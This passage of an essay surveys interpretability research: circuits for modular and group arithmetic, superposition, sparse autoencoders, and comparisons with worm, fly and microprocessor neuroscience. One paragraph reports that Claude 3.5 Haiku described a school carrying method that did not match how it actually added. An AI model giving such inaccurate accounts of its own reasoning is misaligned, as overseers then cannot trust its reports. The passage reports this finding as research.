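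The disagreement is partly about how much detail a description of the network should include. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. Likewise, each frequency in the network favours some answers over others, and the right answer is the one that all the frequencies favour. Because 113 is prime, the sets of favoured answers don't have sharp boundaries. Nanda and colleagues' account holds at this level of description, but their more specific claim, that the middle of the network multiplies sines and cosines to add angles,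 is in doubt.

### The dispute over group multiplication

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Together they form the symmetric group S₅. Researchers trained small networks to output the combined rearrangement for each of the 14,400 pairs.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the rotation idea to this task. Rotations and rearrangements can both be written as matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. They proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer.

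Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. A typical unit took only a few distinct values, depending on which coset an input belonged to. A coset is a family of rearrangements, such as all those that put object 4 first. The contributions from the two inputs cancelled when the combined rearrangement belonged to a certain coset. If they did not cancel, the network could rule that coset out, and it could reach the answer by ruling out enough of them. Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fitted this account, because functions that are constant on cosets correlate with the matrix entries.

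Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks. It predicted that reversing the sign of one input's contribution would stop the cancelling, and doing so reduced accuracy to zero. Reversing both signs had no effect, as predicted. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value function lowered the loss, which their account also predicted but the matrix account does not explain.

Passing these interventions was weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that the account could not fit, and the results still appeared to support the account.

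Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a proof about accuracy. They built an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes and calculated the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeds the others. Then they calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Where the margin is bigger than this possible error, the real network must be right. If an explanation leaves something open, the proof has to use the worst case.

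On 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. Wu and colleagues' own account, which combines cosets and matrices, guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as checking every pair. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half. When they inspected these networks, they found many departed from their account in ways they had not noticed before.

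The coset account was incomplete but not simply false. Units do respond to cosets, as Wu and colleagues saw in all their networks. In that account, the two contributions cancel for one family of answers, but it doesn't give their size for the others. If they nearly cancelled for many of the others too, the network would fit the description and still get sums wrong, so fitting the description does not show that a network works. This hardly matters with 14,400 pairs, since anyone can run them all. Nobody can test every input to a chatbot, and an unexplained part of its mechanism could make it behave badly on inputs that no test included.

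### Addition inside language models

Language models, which are not trained only on sums, also use circles to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that several models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that goes round as it climbs. Deleting the helix from a layer's activations damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole layer. The helix did not capture everything the models represent about numbers, since other numerical tasks needed further structure.

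The circles in these models have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The network trained modulo 113 had no decimal digits in its training data, and it learned frequencies that have no special meaning to people. This difference suggests that training on human text makes a model's methods more like human conventions, at least in arithmetic.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It stores the months in a circle, a familiar shape that could easily mislead a researcher into thinking the model finds the answer by turning the circle six places. When the researchers took activations from the prompt "6+8=" and inserted them into a question about months, the model tended to answer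 February. When they inserted activations from the months question into a sum, it tended to output 14 and never a month. The same 28 perceptron units do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats this shared mechanism as a reason to trust the model on sums it has not seen, as long as the mechanism stays in use. But the answer can be wrong even if one part of the computation is reliable. Llama got 82 percent of months right on questions up to a year ahead. On some questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, it had often computed the correct total (30 in this case) but failed to turn it into a month.

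Asking a model how it adds is not a reliable substitute for this work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the total while another finds that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human writing, and its explanation did not match what it had done.

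### Known mathematics in an unexpected place

These results are evidence against a simple version of the ontology claim, that if no person would use a method, no person can understand it. Nobody adds by turning five circles at once, but a few lines of school trigonometry are enough to describe the method.

Sometimes a network looks alien only because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. In 2024, a team reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a simple pattern appears once each number is relabelled as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴. Multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁷, which equals 3, and 6 × 4 = 24 does leave remainder 3. The network adds these exponents by rotation, like the hand of a clock.

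But number theorists have known this relabelling for two centuries. Nanda and colleagues recognised the trigonometric identities because they had learned them elsewhere, and they already knew the right answer to every sum. The ontology claim is about concepts that no person has yet, so a task that people already fully understood cannot test it. A system that outplays every human at chess comes closer to testing it, because its concepts may be new even to experts.

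There is also a selection effect, because researchers first explained the networks with neat circles. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained had them, as did about 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these for later. Later work suggests that many such networks share a strategy, but several teams needed more than two years to get that far with one of the simplest tasks in the field. This supports the complexity claim more than the ontology claim.

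## Superposition and sparse autoencoders at growing scale

The networks in the previous section each had a handful of circles to explain. A language model may represent millions of features in activations with only a few thousand entries. This is possible only through superposition, in which features share dimensions and overlap. Superposition provides much of the support for the complexity claim, because overlapping features are hard to separate and a more capable model could have more overlapping features.

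Superposition would also explain why single neurons are poor units of study. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention components are no better. A probe finds only concepts a researcher has already named, so looking for unexpected ones requires a way to break up activations without labels.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a very small network. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then reconstructs the original:

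h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions, and b is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the important features.

The researchers gave one such network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80 percent of inputs, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

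Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Corners further apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. If feature 1 alone is active, with a value of 1, the readings for the five features are

1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

Features 2 and 5 look slightly active although they are absent. A bias of −0.31 brings them down to zero, and ReLU removes the negative readings. That leaves 0.69 for feature 1, which the network can bring back up to 1 by using longer directions. The table shows the outputs with directions of length 1 and the same bias:

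| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 2 are active together, the output shows both correctly. But features 1 and 3 nearly cancel each other and make feature 2 look active, so the output contains only feature 2, which was absent. Such mistakes are rare when features are rarely active. If each of the five features is zero 90 percent of the time, two or more are active on only about 8 percent of inputs.

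### Room for many more features

Five directions are a tight fit in two dimensions, but the room grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose each direction is a list of n random signs, scaled to length 1. The overlap between two such directions is the average of n random signs, which mostly cancel and leave something around 1/√n. The chance that an overlap exceeds some tolerance ε, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Since N directions form about N²/2 pairs, the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below

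N² · e^(−nε²/2)

If N randomly chosen directions are expected to include fewer than one pair that misses being perpendicular by more than a tolerance ε, then some choice of N directions has no such pair. N can therefore be as large as e^(nε²/4), which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. With a tolerance of 0.1, the argument guarantees about 22,000 nearly perpendicular directions in 4,000 dimensions and 485 million in 8,000.

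The complexity claim would be very strong if models used all of this room, but a network also has to compute its features, and that takes parameters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proof by Adler and Shavit about certain families of simple logical tasks. A network design that can handle every task in such a family needs on the order of d log d bits of parameters to compute d features. The proof concerns the worst case within those families, so it sets no limit for a particular language model. It does suggest that the number of features a model can compute grows roughly with its parameter count rather than exponentially with its width.

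### How a sparse autoencoder works

Elhage and colleagues knew the features in their network because they had invented them. In a trained language model researchers have to estimate the features, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This second network takes an activation h from one layer and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

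Each item on the list is a latent. The first formula gives its strength fᵢ on this input, and dᵢ is its direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity so that only a few latents are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction. The penalty also weakens latents that should be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed it and kept only the k strongest latents on each input.

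Whether a latent is a feature of the model depends on the definition of a feature, which researchers have not settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a protein-folding program such as AlphaFold has learned that chemists do not yet understand. The third, which they preferred, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. A sparse autoencoder uses none of these definitions. Its loss rewards accurate reconstructions that use few latents, and the latents that achieve this need not be the units in which the model computes.

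Researchers label a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues examined one latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that they had picked because it was easy to interpret. It responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. They had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the label. The texts that activated the latent most strongly all matched, while those that activated it more weakly included some about other bridges and tourist attractions.

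Labels of this kind can be convincing even when they describe nothing the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people sets of top sentences for various directions in BERT, an early language model. People found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that lie in the same direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction.

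### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In 2023, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues recall that a major concern at the time was whether the method could work on the best models. In May 2024 they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Some latents responded to famous people or cities, others to security flaws in code, flattery or deception. Many responded to the same concept in several languages. The researchers warned against reading too much into the latents for deception,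 since a model can represent lying without doing it.

About 65 percent of the latents in the largest autoencoder were dead, compared with 2 percent in the smallest, where "dead" means that they did not respond to any of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI largely solved this problem a month later by changing how the autoencoder's weights are initialized and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, and only 7 percent of its latents were dead.

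They also measured how much of GPT-4's ability survived when they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent on another common measure, which compares the damage with the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The comparison with a weaker model is more informative, and it is worrying for interpretability because the abilities that separate GPT-4 from the weaker model probably include its most advanced ones, which are the ones the objection is about.

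Both teams found that their autoencoders improved predictably with size and computing power. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance in GPT-4's activations that an autoencoder with n latents leaves unexplained. With 128 latents active at a time, it comes to about

2.1 · n^(−0.22) + 0.18

Adding latents reduces only the first term, and halving that term takes about 23 times as many latents. The amount of training text needed also grew in proportion to n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If these trends held, halving the first term would take nearly 180 times as much computing power. The second term, 18 percent of the variance, would remain however large the autoencoder became.

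Each of these autoencoders reads a single layer, so covering a whole model multiplies the computing power needed. Shi and colleagues report that Google's open collection of over 400 autoencoders required more than a fifth as much computing power as training GPT-3. The collection covers every layer of two small models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of a third. A leading AI company can afford that, so the fear that the method would not run on large models was wrong. But the returns diminish steeply, as the complexity claim would predict.

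### What the reconstruction leaves out

The 18 percent floor for GPT-4 is an extrapolation beyond the largest autoencoders trained. Engels and colleagues found a similar floor, 18.6 percent, when they fitted a formula of the same form to autoencoders for the 9-billion-parameter Google model. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because the floor depends on how many latents are active at once.

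A sparse autoencoder could fail to reconstruct part of an activation for several reasons. Some features may be too rare for it to learn, and others, such as the circle of weekdays, do not fit on a single direction. The model may also hold information that is spread densely across its activations and has no sparse description. The error is partly systematic, since Engels and colleagues could predict its size from the activation, and larger autoencoders did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

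The share of variance an autoencoder misses is a poor guide to how much the missing part matters. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 latents for the highest-variance direction at one point in a model, yet changing that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. Conversely, a part with little variance can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split a model's representation of a concept into a part tied to the words the model was disposed to produce, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to generate members of a category and swapped one of these parts for the matching part of another concept. Swapping the small part put the other concept among the top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. The fifth of GPT-4's activations that an autoencoder misses could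 therefore be unimportant, or it could contain what an investigator is looking for.

Researchers see the gap more directly when they trace whole computations through a sparse substitute for part of the model. In one 18-layer model, 39 percent of the influence from input to output still passed through the errors of a substitute with 10 million latents, meaning the activity it failed to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged that such tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

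### Splitting and absorption

A larger autoencoder often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. This splitting could reflect finer detail in the model, but it also happens when there is none. Makelov and colleagues generated data in two clusters, so that it had exactly two features. An autoencoder with 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower loss on this data than the best possible autoencoder with two. In GPT-2 small, they found that a simple binary property, the position of names in a sentence, was spread over at least ten latents, and the inputs that activated these latents had no obvious pattern.

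Many of the latents treated as basic features may themselves be combinations of more basic ones. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions one autoencoder had found in GPT-2 and trained a second autoencoder on them. With only 2,304 latents, the second autoencoder explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each.

Absorption is more troubling for safety because it leaves gaps in latents that look reliable. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", since it begins with S, but then the activity penalty applies to both. The autoencoder can avoid one of these penalties by adding the S direction to the direction for "short" and leaving the S latent inactive. The reconstruction is just as accurate, so the loss is lower with the gap than without it.

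Chanin and colleagues found this case in a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The S latent agreed well with a probe for the letter but did not respond to "short". When they deleted the latent for "short", the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Across many autoencoders, average absorption rates reached about 35 percent and rose with the number of latents. The measurements cover only first letters and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, so the rate for other concepts could be quite different. But the same mechanism could stop a latent for deception from responding to some familiar type of deception, and its top examples would not show this.

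Using fewer latents does not solve the problem, because an autoencoder with fewer latents than the model has features tends to merge features that often occur together. Researchers therefore cannot find the right set of features just by changing the autoencoder's size.

### Different features from different seeds

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can end with different latents. Leask and colleagues compared two autoencoders with 3,072 latents each. For 94 percent of the latents in one, they found a latent in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That similarity is far higher than chance would produce, but it still allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between the two directions. These autoencoders were also tiny compared with those for GPT-4.

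Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) studied which latents reappear across runs. The stable ones carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns and had little effect individually. But as a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so a description of the whole group may be reliable even when a description of a single latent is not.

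Another result casts more doubt on the directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fixed part of an autoencoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well written labels predicted their latents and 0.73 on editing a model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. However, an autoencoder with random directions did much worse in a stricter test by Makelov and colleagues, which required precise control over how a model chooses between two names. Training the directions therefore makes a difference, but it barely changes several of the usual scores.

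### Whether superposition grows with capability

The complexity claim holds only if superposition, or at least the number of features, keeps growing as models improve. In the toy model, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, as long as there were plenty left to learn. The number of features per dimension depended on how rare the features were, so a larger network had more features to analyse but no more of them per dimension.

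*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects superposition to the fact that larger models predict text better. Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition in their version of the toy model by adjusting how training shrinks or grows the weights. With little superposition, the error came from features the network had dropped, and how it fell with width depended on how common each feature was. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature and the error came from overlaps between feature directions. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m in m dimensions, so the error also fell as 1/m.

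They then examined four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final layer, which turns activations into predictions. As model width m increased, the squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the error that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91. This supports their account, although depth and other factors also change with size. If their account is right, a wider model holds the same features with less interference, the opposite of what the complexity claim suggests. But the vocabulary has a fixed size, and they did not examine the middle layers, where a more capable model would form new concepts.

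Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied toy networks with a fixed total of 10,000 features, of which 50 were active at a time on average. Narrow networks stored only some of the features. As width increased, the number of stored features per dimension rose until the network could store nearly all 10,000, then fell because few were left to add. Superposition would follow the same pattern in language models if the supply of useful features were limited. Nobody knows whether it is, and a model that makes discoveries in mathematics may keep adding to that supply.

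Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for growth. In a series of models built like GPT-4, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents helped them less. This fits the complexity claim. However, the researchers allowed every model 32 active latents, and a larger model may simply use more features at once. The comparison shows that larger models are harder to describe with a fixed number of active latents, but leaves open how fast the number of features grows.

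### Models trained to be sparse

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by training models whose internals are easier to separate. This may make the models less accurate, since Liu and colleagues found that toy networks of the same width had higher error when they used less superposition. They propose encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones. That would give developers a commercial reason to make models harder to read.

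Language models also seem to lose capability when they are made easier to interpret. In 2025, Gao and other researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they report that they could trace simple tasks through small, readable circuits. Making the weights sparser reduced capability, though larger models had a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. The researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny number compared with commercial systems.

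Some results suggest that the conflict is not inevitable. Kong and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logic puzzles, the neurons responded to fewer unrelated things and accuracy rose. Image classifiers also improved. Splitting neurons at random worked nearly as well, so the gain seems to come from having more neurons, which take more memory and computing time on ordinary hardware. The language models described earlier met their interpretability constraints better as they grew, which is further evidence against a fixed conflict. None of these results comes from a model near the frontier, and for now developers who want the most capable system have little reason to train it this way.

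### What the method is for in 2026

Researchers no longer expect a sparse autoencoder to find the one correct list of a model's features. Sharkey and colleagues ask whether the method's assumptions are true or merely useful, and the results on feature splitting and random seeds suggest they are merely useful.

Researchers also don't expect sparse autoencoders to beat simpler tools at finding a property they can already name. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on autoencoder latents with ordinary probes when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the training examples. The ordinary probes did better on average in all four settings. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and other simple methods also beat autoencoders at steering models. Findings like these contributed to a change of strategy at Google DeepMind.

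Shi and colleagues' September 2026 survey still lists a range of uses for the method, including monitoring concepts, editing or removing particular knowledge, tracing computations, and comparing a model before and after further training. The method is also one of several tools used in audits for hidden goals. Its main advantage is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. A latent can point them to something unexpected, which they must then confirm by intervening on the model. This makes the method useful for exploration. But a fifth or more of the activations remain unexplained, and latents that look sound can have gaps, so failing to find a dangerous feature is weak evidence that the model has none.

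## The worm, the microprocessor and neuroscience

Sparse autoencoders are only a few years old, so they may have gaps only because the field is young. Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for much longer, and sceptics of interpretability use their record to argue that time will not help. Decades of research have not produced a full account of how even a worm's nervous system controls its behaviour. The largest artificial networks are vastly bigger, so these sceptics expect researchers to fail to understand them too.

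The argument depends on neuroscience and interpretability being slow for the same reason. Neuroscience may be slow because it lacks data. Nobody can record every neuron in a human brain, or rerun the same thought with one connection changed, but researchers can do both with an artificial network. Or it may be slow because a system with many interacting parts is hard to understand even with complete data, in which case artificial networks will be hard to understand too. A worm and an old computer chip help separate these explanations, because researchers have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and had complete data on the chip.

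### What the worm's wiring leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, researchers published its connectome, a map of the connections between those neurons. They had spent a decade tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images, as Kyllmann and Keesey recount in *Connectomes* (2026), a review of the field.

The map has helped researchers understand particular circuits, such as the neurons involved in crawling backwards. But it shows only where neurons touch, not how strongly one neuron affects another, or even whether one excites or inhibits the other. For instance, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY, yet it excites AIY by releasing another kind of chemical.

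In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured these effects directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a laser and recorded the others in the head. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 6 percent of these pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Many directly connected pairs showed no such effect.

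The researchers also simulated the worm from its wiring and stimulated each simulated neuron in turn. They compared the predicted responses with the real ones using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the researchers rescaled its predictions to best fit the measurements. The score improved when they also fitted the strength and sign of every connection, but it remained poor.

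One reason is that neurons can also signal outside the wiring, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, yet many neurons responded when the researchers activated it. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, three of the strongest responses to RID shrank or disappeared. The wiring may also be somewhat more informative than the score suggests, because the simulation's assumptions about timing may have been wrong, and the real worms were immobilised and came from a sluggish strain.

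The measured effects predicted which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm better than the wiring did. Missing data therefore seem to explain much of the slow progress. But a table of which neurons affect which others does not yet explain how a worm chooses when to turn.

Simulations of the worm are still partial in 2026. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses a simulation to find groups of neurons that act together. The simulation leaves out the drifting chemicals, and its groups differ from those in Randi and colleagues' data. Data on the worm's wiring, genes and activity are also in separate collections. *CeDNe* (Moza and Zhang, 2025) describes the lack of a common framework as an obstacle and offers software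 to combine the data.

A simulation can behave realistically without being accurate. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and colleagues connected the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulation walked much like a fly, though worms have no legs, and the researchers conclude that it is biologically meaningless. Networks that add modulo 113 pose the same problem, because two different methods can give identical answers.

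### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring

Fruit flies have about 400 times as many neurons as the worm. Researchers published the wiring of a whole adult fly's brain in 2024, and within months it had led to better predictions than the worm's wiring had in decades.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They knew how many synapses, or points of contact, link each type of cell to the others, but not how strong a synapse is or how quickly each neuron responds. They built a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, wired like the fly's. Because they assumed that cells of the same type behave alike, only 734 numbers remained unknown. They set those numbers by training the network to detect motion in video, without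 using any recordings from flies.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some cells respond more to light getting brighter and others to it getting dimmer. Together, the ten versions correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which it was known. They also identified the two families of cells known to detect the direction of motion. When the researchers gave the unknown numbers random values, the network still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light but did poorly on direction. Training did not help much if the network had only a rough outline of which cell types connect. The predictions needed both the detailed wiring and knowledge of the circuit's task.

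Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used an even simpler model for the whole brain. A simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When neuron j fires, the voltage of neuron i changes by

w · sⱼ · nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, sⱼ is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and w is the effect of a single synapse. The researchers took every other value from earlier work and adjusted only w.

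They then predicted which of 106 types of cell would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and used light to activate the same cells in real flies. The model predicted the movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the other 95, four also produced it. The paper gives the accuracy as over 90 percent, but a model that always predicted no movement would have been right for 87 percent of the types. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are stronger evidence. The wiring also mattered in a related test. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, stimulating the simulated sugar sensors activated the motor neuron for this movement in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them before the shuffle.

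The model missed a cell called Phantom, possibly because its simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so it cannot show the effect of a neuron that quiets already active ones. It also missed a cell called Usnea, which seems to depend on a kind of chemical signalling that wiring does not show.

Sometimes wiring alone has been enough to suggest what a circuit does. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) proposed that six cell types in the fly's visual system help it see shapes. Kyllmann and Keesey report that later recordings confirmed a predicted function for three of them.

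None of this amounts to a full account of a fly. After Janelia Research Campus released its *Male CNS Connectome*, which covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of these relied on training added around the connectome. He writes that simulating the whole path from sensing to movement in an intact connectome is still a research problem. He also points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning matters more in the cortex of mammals. Language models are more like the cortex, because nearly everything they can do comes from training. But researchers have the weights, which are the exact result of that training.

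Neuroscience has done better with small brains than the argument assumes, and much of the improvement came from better data. This supports the view that the field has been slow for reasons that do not apply to artificial networks, although the microprocessor is evidence against it.

### Three games on a chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies the standard methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built an exact simulation. The simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were behaviours of an animal.

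Neuroscientists often study damaged brains to find out what each part does. Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of another 200 stopped two, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude from the last group that some transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

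This would be wrong, because the transistors perform small general operations that any game can use. An adder, for example, adds numbers column by column and carries a 1 where necessary. If a fault makes it carry a 1 into the first column every time, 2 + 3 gives 6. If Donkey Kong needs an ordinary addition to start up and the other two games do not, only Donkey Kong will crash. The experiment correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs the part, but it does not show that the part is specific to that game.

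Neuroscientists also commonly measure how a neuron's firing changes with something in the outside world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few switched on much more often at particular brightness levels. None of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness, although a neuroscientist might have said that these transistors represent brightness. The pattern probably arose because both the chip's work and the look of the screen change between stages of the game.

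More elaborate methods were partly successful. One tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, affect its accumulator, where results collect. But in Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some matched the clock that synchronizes the chip's operations, and one matched the signal for reading from or writing to memory. These are real features of the chip, but listing them does not explain how it computes.

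Students of electrical engineering understand the chip in layers. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and the processor uses these to carry out one instruction after another. None of the methods recovered this structure. Jonas and Kording think neuroscientists "would not understand [the chip] given the approaches they are currently taking", but not that it is beyond them.

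### Whether complete access is enough

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah gives the standard reply to comparisons with neuroscience. He thinks his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's, and the first reason he gives is that he can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes. Researchers also know the strength of every connection, which no connectome provides. They can copy a network, change one number and run it again on the same input, without noise or cell fatigue. Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to test two thirds of the pairs of neurons in the worm's head, whereas a computer could test every pair in an artificial network of 302 units in seconds.

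The speed of research matters for the lag claim. It took researchers 37 years to get from a map of the worm's wiring to a map of how its signals spread, and AI developers will not wait that long. But interpretability researchers can run far more experiments in a year than worm researchers can, and anyone with a copy of the same network can repeat them exactly.

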